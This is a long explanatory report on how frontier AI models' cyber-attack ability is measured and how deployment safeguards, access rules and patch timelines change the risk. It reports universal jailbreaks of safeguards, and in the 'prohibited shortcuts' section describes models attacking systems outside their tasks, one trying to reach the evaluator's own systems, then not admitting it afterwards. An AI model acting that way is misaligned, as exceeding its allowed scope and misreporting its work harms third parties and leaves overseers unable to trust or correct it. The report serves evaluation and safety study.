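# Assessing the cyber-attack capability of frontier AI models within the systems that deploy them

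## From what a model can do to what can be done with it

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Developers and government bodies test how well they do this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of such testing, which began in November 2023 and covered more than 30 frontier models, the most capable of their time. Developers use test results to decide who can access a new model and under what restrictions. Some have also adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards.

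A test score measures a model's ability, but harm also depends on many other factors. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) break expected harm into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They regard a capability score as an imperfect proxy for expected harm.

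People also use a model only as part of a deployment system, which includes the model and its tools, safeguards, access rules, monitoring and partner arrangements. A system-level assessment covers the risk from the model as deployed. The cases of 2025 and 2026 raise the questions of how far evaluators can carry out such an assessment and how much its result differs from the model's score.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

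A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns the flaw into unauthorised access or control. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit, since a flaw that crashes a program may not let an attacker take control of it.

A flaw's value to an attacker also changes over time. Suppose there is a flaw in an open-source library (a free component whose code anyone can read) that a web browser uses to open image files. This example and the dates below are invented, but the waits before the update ships and before half of users install it follow published figures.

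| Date in 2026 | Event | State of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A researcher finds the flaw | Zero-day |
| 4 March | The researcher reports it privately to the library's maintainers | Zero-day, with a 90-day deadline running |
| 16 April | The maintainers publish corrected code | N-day; no update for users yet |
| 5 May | The browser ships an update with the correction | N-day; users can protect themselves |
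| 17 June | Half of users have installed the update | N-day on the other half of machines |
| 30 September | Nearly all users have installed it | N-day on the few that remain |

Until 16 April the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the maintainer does not know about it. Anyone else who finds it during those weeks can attack every user of the browser.

The private report on 4 March begins a coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a standard guide, also lists as stakeholders the companies that build the faulty component into their own products, the organizations that coordinate between them, and whoever runs the finished software.

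The length of the delay is disputed. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days. If a fix reaches users within that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later, which would be 4 June in the imaginary case. Google's researchers had earlier let vendors set the date, and found that many fixes took over six months and some never came. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. Under a 30-day limit, the imaginary flaw would have become public on 3 April, 13 days before a fix existed, unless the maintainers had obtained the 14-day extension the policy allows.

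The corrected code, or patch, makes the flaw an N-day, a vulnerability that is already public or fixed but still present on machines that nobody has updated. Attackers study patches to learn what they repair, so Google Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure. From 16 April to 5 May, attackers can read the fix but users cannot yet install it. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls this the "upstream patch gap". *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports the same median wait, 19 days, for 18 security patches to the Firefox browser, which updates itself and is among the quicker products.

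The whole patch gap runs from when a fix becomes visible until users have it installed, so it closes on a different day for each machine. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically offers an update to 90% of a fleet within seven days and forces a restart on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. Most organisations are slower. The telecoms company Verizon puts the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The table uses those 43 days as the point when half of users have the fix, which is approximate because Verizon measures how long organisations take to patch each flaw, not the share of individual users who have patched. On this schedule, half the browser's users are still exposed on 17 June, 13 days after the technical details came out.

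### Puzzles, practice networks and scaffolds

One of the two basic kinds of test that recur in the public record is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Because the string is either right or wrong, a computer can mark the attempts, and evaluators can run hundreds of them. The UK AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need, from beginner level to problems that usually require more than ten years in the field. It first saw a model complete a task at the top level in 2025.

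Solving puzzles does not show whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence. To test this, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack. One of the Institute's ranges has nine flags along the route, each of which takes a sequence of actions to reach, so the evaluator can see how far an attack got as well as whether it finished.

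In either test the model needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A better scaffold raises the score of an unchanged model. When the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, success on its cyber development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The Institute's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text-processing budget that an unrefined one needed. Such work is part of elicitation, an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation produces a low score that a more patient attacker could beat, so it is safer to treat a score as the model's minimum ability than as its maximum.

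Developers use refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account controls as safeguards against misuse of the models they host. A classifier is an automatic filter that flags or blocks harmful requests and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. By its 2025 trends report, the Institute had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. To find one for biological misuse, experts needed ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

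### Five conditions behind one score

The same model with the same score can pose different risks. The tools around it, its safeguards and who has access affect what an attacker can get from it. What the attacker can then do with the output depends on who learns of the flaws the model finds and how fast fixes spread.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example of the effect of tools. A very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, searched a test program for nine planted flaws. It found all nine when it ran inside a pipeline with pattern-matching rules, a hand-made set of attack examples and automatic crash checks. Without the hand-made parts, it found none that a crash could confirm, and two by the looser test of citing the right line of code. The result is good evidence that a pipeline's score can be misleading if read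 as a score for the model inside it. It is weak evidence about what small models can do to real software, because the experiment used a single target and the pipeline's builders had put much of the necessary knowledge into the pipeline.

Developers' own thresholds also assume that a model has suitable tools and access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the company's model GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI meant that, "with the right tools and access", the model could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

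Safeguards reduce what a user can get the model to do, unless the user bypasses them. Access rules determine who can use the model and which version they get. Many developers' restrictions also obstruct legitimate security work, because a defender checking a system and an intruder attacking it make similar requests. Developers usually address this through trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and defensive purpose they have checked. Even under its trusted-access scheme for GPT-5.5, OpenAI still blocked activity such as credential theft and the exploitation of third parties' systems.

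None of these safeguards works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The UK AI Security Institute points out that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any accompanying filter. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies it does not host.

Who learns of a flaw matters because the same discovery can lead to a repair or an attack. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to large technology firms and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before others with similar models found them. Restricting access in this way limits who can use the model and determines who first learns of the flaws it finds. However, telling maintainers about a flaw does not ensure that it is fixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026)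 had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of those reports were recent, and Anthropic may not have heard of every patch, but the backlog is large even allowing for this.

The number of targets an exploit still works against depends on how quickly they are patched, and a model's score does not reflect this. An N-day exploit fails against a browser that has automatically installed the patch, but it may work for a long time against medical devices and industrial control systems, which Xiao and colleagues note are often patched only during fixed maintenance windows.

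### Testing with safeguards off and on

In June 2026, Anthropic released two products with the same model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of vetted partners. In Fable 5, a monitor checks the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier model. If the monitor and classifier together block a request, most versions of the product send it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

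One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 markers the model reaches on the way to full control. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 markers and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, and did not include separate cyber scores for it in the system card.

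Both results are useful, for different purposes. The score with safeguards off estimates what the model itself can do, and so the capability available to Anthropic's vetted partners. It also approximates what an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak, because the UK AI Security Institute found that jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. Only a run with safeguards on shows what a member of the public gets from Fable 5, provided that person does not try to bypass them. Anthropic did not try to bypass them in the cyber evaluations it published at launch.

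Evaluators therefore also need a test in which someone attacks the safeguards. According to Anthropic, an outside bug bounty, a scheme that invites people to look for weaknesses, found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first trial. Such tests measure how much time and skill a bypass takes, but they cannot establish that none exists. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. The safeguards also obstruct some harmless work, because the company tuned the classifiers to err on the side of caution. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

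### The models that recur

Several models in the later cases reached different users at different times, so a single release date can mislead. OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 to paying customers a day before outside developers could build it into their own programs (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). OpenAI agreed to a US government request to release GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group first; Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* dates the announcement to 26 June. Riegler and colleagues report that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers the same month to comply with a US export-control directive, which the government lifted on 30 June. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) marks the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, two days after the company announced the model's Critical rating.

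| Model | Developer | Date | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Project Glasswing partners only |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | Paying ChatGPT and Codex users; outside developers from 24 April |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | General public, with cyber classifiers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Glasswing partners, with cyber safeguards lifted |
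| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June 2026 | At first, a small group of trusted partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Broad release, in tiers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | Public release |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | See the section on open-weight models |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 2026 | See the section on open-weight models |

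## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models before and after release. With developers' permission, AISI switches off their cyber classifiers to measure a model's underlying ability. Its scores therefore apply to a model and a scaffold without much of the deployment system.

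AISI measures attack ability with a suite of narrow capture-the-flag tasks and a set of cyber ranges.

### Ninety-five narrow tasks

The suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tiers are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice task needs less than a year of experience, by the AI Security Institute's grading. The model might have to work out what a compiled program does without its source code, or find a weakness in a web application.

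The AI Security Institute (AISI) limits the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, in each run. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the limit was 2.5 million tokens for the two easier tiers of tasks and 50 million for the two harder ones. AISI averaged five runs for each recent model. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, about a year after a model first completed one.

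AISI reported a second figure for the same model on the same tier, 68.6%, when it compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 came out slightly ahead on expert tasks in that comparison. It is unclear why Mythos Preview's figure fell, but chance could explain it. If the 95 tasks were spread evenly over the tiers, the expert tier would hold about 24, and five runs at each would give about 120 results. The standard error on a 73% success rate would then be about four percentage points, roughly the size of the gap. A revised set of tasks could also explain the drop. The later figure is better for comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 because AISI reported the two models side by side.

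### How fast task length is growing

AISI also uses the narrow suite to track progress over time. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. This estimate applies to tasks that resemble those in the suite.

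AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The revision raises the horizon's implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above even the faster curve, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new trend.

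The suite has become too easy, which is part of the difficulty. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. When a model almost never fails, evaluators cannot find the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, so the upper end of the estimate is very uncertain.

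The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, with few timings for the longest, and used experts' estimates for the rest. The curve is based on a small number of models, but the pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Using a token cap and a simple scaffold makes models from different years comparable but understates what the recent ones can do.

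Results from METR, a research non-profit that tracks a broader set of software tasks, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. Two separate sets of tasks therefore point to a doubling every few months, but neither supports a precise rate, and AISI does not offer its curve as a forecast. The horizon also covers only isolated skills, not complete attacks.

### Three simulated networks

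The Last Ones, the range with nine flags mentioned earlier, simulates a small company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. AISI's April post estimates that a human would need 20 hours, while the abstract of *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, estimates 14 hours for an expert. Because both figures are estimates, comparisons between a model's speed and a human's on this range are rough at best.

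Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. Part of the attack goes through ordinary office IT, and a model can fail there before its skill with industrial equipment is tested.

Zero Energy is the newest and hardest of the ranges. It represents the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The designers listed the threats the network would face and had experts review its security, as they might for a real company.

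The more important difference is that AISI planted weaknesses in its earlier ranges so that a route to the goal existed, whereas *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes Zero Energy as having no intentionally planted route. A model that completes Zero Energy has therefore found a path that the designers and reviewers missed, rather than one that the evaluators knew was there, as in The Last Ones. This is closer to the position of an attacker facing a real company. Failure is harder to interpret on such a network, since it might mean only that no route exists.

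### Complete attacks, from April to December

Until the spring of 2026, no model that AISI had tested could finish either of the first two ranges. Its paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69%, but those steps represent only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of expert work because the later steps take longer. Step counts therefore overstate the progress of a model that stalls partway. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of seven steps.

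Larger token budgets raised these scores without requiring more skill from the person running the model. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and scores had not levelled off by then. An attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect to get further than AISI's runs did.

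AISI's reports since then contain the first complete attacks.

| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks | Budget or median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None | Up to 100 million tokens |
| About 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
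| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, updated result | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | No solve |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished | $429 per solve |
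| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 per solve |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps on The Last Ones in April, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. On Cooling Tower it got stuck in the office-IT part, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, completed that range. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from general release by then, but the result matters for any such decision because a test result applies to only one checkpoint, and a developer can keep improving a model after its evaluators have reported.

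Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, and GPT-5.5's two results differ by a single run. A first success on a range that no model had finished is better evidence of progress, because it shows that the model can complete the attack.

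The Zero Energy results are less ambiguous. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on that network, and GPT-6 Astra's only unsuccessful run was cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. Press coverage led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the model's median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Some reports compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how a human attacker would have done.

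AISI had expected the range to last much longer. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical, because the models had devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

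It is harder to say how much models improved between April and December. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference, and it has not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy. The clearest comparison is between the models that were tested on Zero Energy. The two Astra models succeeded every time they finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

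### Which way the conditions bias the result

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards that are active in public use. The score therefore overstates the risk from an ordinary user of the public product, by an unknown amount. Safeguards can make a large difference, as they did in Anthropic's launch test of Claude Fable 5. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested, between 10 and 13 November, was also a pre-release one, and OpenAI told reporters that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests.

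The bias largely disappears when the attacker has bypassed the safeguards or is running an open-weight model. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a test with safeguards disabled also gives some warning of the capabilities that may be available to anyone within a year.

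The results also overstate the risk to a well-run organisation because the ranges had no human defenders. The first two had no defensive tools either, and setting off alerts had no consequences for a model, so AISI limited its claim about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems. Zero Energy added automated security controls but still had no team to notice an intrusion and respond. Its results therefore cannot show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. The median run took more than 15 hours, so a team on watch would have had time to intervene, though a model told to stay hidden might behave differently. The results overstate the risk less for a company that has nobody watching its network.

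In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model begins with a foothold inside the network, so neither range tests whether it could get in from outside. AISI meant Zero Energy to be more demanding but made a mistake in setting it up, which, according to Thesis9, gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI considers that they in effect began from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

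Because of the error, the Zero Energy result is poor evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company from the open internet, but it is still good evidence that, once inside, the model can find its own way through a network that specialists had tried to secure. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately, which should show how much the extra access helped.

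Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would give an attacker more possible ways in, but the attacker would also have more to search through before finding one.

Other conditions make the scores too low. The models had no internet access in Zero Energy, but a real attacker would have it. For that reason, AISI has enabled access in other tests, including one that led to an incident in July 2026 in which test agents acted against real people and organisations. Token limits and simple scaffolds also lower the scores. AISI describes the Zero Energy result as a lower bound and believes the models can probably do more.

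How much each of these biases matters depends on who is attacking whom, so no single correction fits every case. Safeguards matter most when the attacker is a member of the public with an ordinary account. When the attacker has an unrestricted model and a foothold in a company with no security team, most of the reasons for discounting AISI's result no longer apply, and the limits on tokens and tools suggest that the true risk is higher than the score.

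### Attempts to take prohibited shortcuts

All of these scores rest on the assumption that a model that recovered the flag used the kind of attack the task was meant to test. On 21 July 2026 AISI published a check on that assumption, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The tests allow hacking, but only against the designated target. Common violations included searching the internet for the answer and attacking systems outside the exercise. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that the model intended to deceive anyone.

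The researchers had a separate language model read the full record of each run and flag violations. They refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against violations people identified by hand to see how many it missed. Because it misses some, AISI treats the resulting violation rates as lower bounds.

All five models attempted to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder gives the rates:

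| Model | Share of runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI infers that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, affect cheating more than raw ability does. The most striking case involved a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

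When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. It often did not mention the shortcut, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

A successful shortcut that goes unnoticed inflates a model's score by crediting it with an ability it did not use. To prevent this, AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has contributed to them. If Mythos Preview had attempted to cheat on expert tasks at its overall rate of 7.8%, and every one of those runs had wrongly counted as a success, its corrected success rate on those tasks would fall from 73% to about 65%. It would still solve most of them. One false success matters more on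 a range with ten attempts, where it would raise a result from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10.

AISI warns that faster release schedules could leave outside evaluators too little time for this review. It also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy makes the review harder in one respect. Reviewers can't compare what the model did with an intended solution, as they can on a range with a planted route, so they have to judge each successful route against the rules of the exercise.

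Removing these runs gives a fairer measure of the skill the task was designed to test, but it also removes behaviour relevant to real attacks. A criminal has no reason to keep a model within an agreed scope, and a model that turns to a neighbouring system when it fails to break into its assigned target may be more useful to an attacker than its corrected score suggests.

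## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from general release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. It still published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety, its first for a model without a general commercial release. In the card, Anthropic attributes the decision to withhold the model largely to its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for that skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's own researchers, traces it to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make the model better at repairing software.

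### Cybench, CyberGym and Firefox 147

Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions. Anthropic could run only 35 of them on its infrastructure and gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each. The model solved all 35 on every attempt.

CyberGym is closer to real security work. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities that people had already found in open-source projects. The model receives a general description of each one and has to locate and trigger it. With one attempt at each, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. The choice of baseline matters more than chance, which can account for only about two percentage points either way on a test of this size. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a later figure of 0.74 for Opus 4.6, which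 cuts the gap from 16 points to nine.

The Firefox 147 test measures whether a model can exploit a flaw, which takes more than triggering it. The test grew out of an experiment that Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in March 2026 in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. They gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits for them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed most of the flaws in version 148, and Anthropic turned the experiment into a repeatable test on version 147.

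The test gives the model 50 groups of crashes and five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. The model earns full marks if it can run code of its own choosing and half marks for partial control. The percentages below come from *Firefox 147*, a third-party reading of the system card's charts. The percentages for the full test match the 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes that Carlini and colleagues report for Mythos Preview.

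| Version of the test | Model | Full code execution | Partial control only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 11.6% |
| All crashes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| Two most exploitable flaws removed | Claude Mythos Preview | 4.4% | 80.8% |
| Two most exploitable flaws removed | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 0% | 7.6% |

Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two, full successes became rare. Across both versions of the test, the model exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The 181 exploits therefore show that Mythos Preview reliably picks out and exploits the weakest points, but not that it can exploit most of the flaws it finds. This limit may not matter much to an attacker, since one working exploit can be enough.

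The test also makes exploitation easier than it would be in practice, because it runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do after taking over one part of the program. A successful exploit in the test is therefore only one part of an attack on a real browser. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview separately wrote an exploit that escaped a browser's sandboxes, but this is a single case with no success rate.

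### What a perfect score leaves out

A common statistical model of testing gives the chance of solving a task as 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), where *a* is the test-taker's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. The chance is 99.3% when *a* exceeds *d* by 5, and raising the difference to 10 adds less than one percentage point. Two AI models of very different ability can therefore both score close to 100% if even the hardest task is easy for both.

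A developer deciding whether to release a new model wants to know how it compares with those it has already released without serious harm. Cybench could no longer provide that comparison. A model slightly better than Opus 4.6 would call for a different decision from one able to break into every major browser, but both might have solved all 35 tasks.

The highest achievable score on a test can also be below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, and suspects that a score of 0.83 is near the practical limit. The instructions do not make it very clear that only the described flaw counts, and frontier models crash the program in some way more than 95% of the time. This may explain why Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym in late 2025, although Anthropic later published a score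 of only 0.67 for that model's successor.

Another weakness of tests built from known flaws is that the model may remember the answer. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, the model referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Zero-days avoid this problem because the training data contains no reports of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on searching real software for zero-days. It ran many copies of the model in isolated environments, usually assigning each a different file, and had another copy filter the reports before people checked the most serious ones.

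In one such search, about a thousand runs over the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. In a more systematic comparison, Anthropic ran its models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning, which suggests that an attacker would not need much expertise to use the model.

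Outsiders could check little of this in April. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest private. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it held those documents at the time, but not that their contents were correct. It also had professional contractors review 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This is fairly strong evidence that the findings were serious, but much weaker evidence that no other model could have made them, because nobody had given a rival model the same budget and software.

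### How deployment entered the decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model. The Anthropic system card states this and concludes that the catastrophic risks the policy covers, including those from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, remained low. The company restricted the model because of what might happen if many people could use it while so much software still had unfixed flaws. There was no published threshold for how much cyber ability was too much, and no published account of what would have to change before a general release.

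Anthropic controlled use of Mythos Preview through vetting and monitoring. The monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and they sort possible misuse into three categories.

| Category | Harmless use | Example | Plan for general-release models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Very rare | Developing computer worms | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exists, but attacks could do significant harm | Developing exploits | Block in many or most cases |
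| Dual use | Frequent, with some potential for harm | Detecting vulnerabilities | None stated |

For the vetted partners, Anthropic monitors all three categories but blocks none, because blocking would interfere with the work the partners joined to do. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the vetting. If an intruder took over a partner's account, the probes might alert Anthropic but would not stop the model from answering.

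Anthropic meant the decision to be temporary for models of this class. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first and eventually to offer Mythos-level models widely. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that on 2 June the company still believed no developer, itself included, had built strong enough safeguards. A week later, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, it made Claude Fable 5 generally available, although the underlying model was, if anything, more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had changed its decision on general release by changing the deployment system around the model. In the June announcement it had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable 5's cautious classifiers gave up some of the precision.

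### The terms of Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began with twelve launch partners, including Anthropic. The others were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations also received access. All of them could use the model only for defensive security, which covers scanning their own and open-source code and simulating attacks on their own systems.

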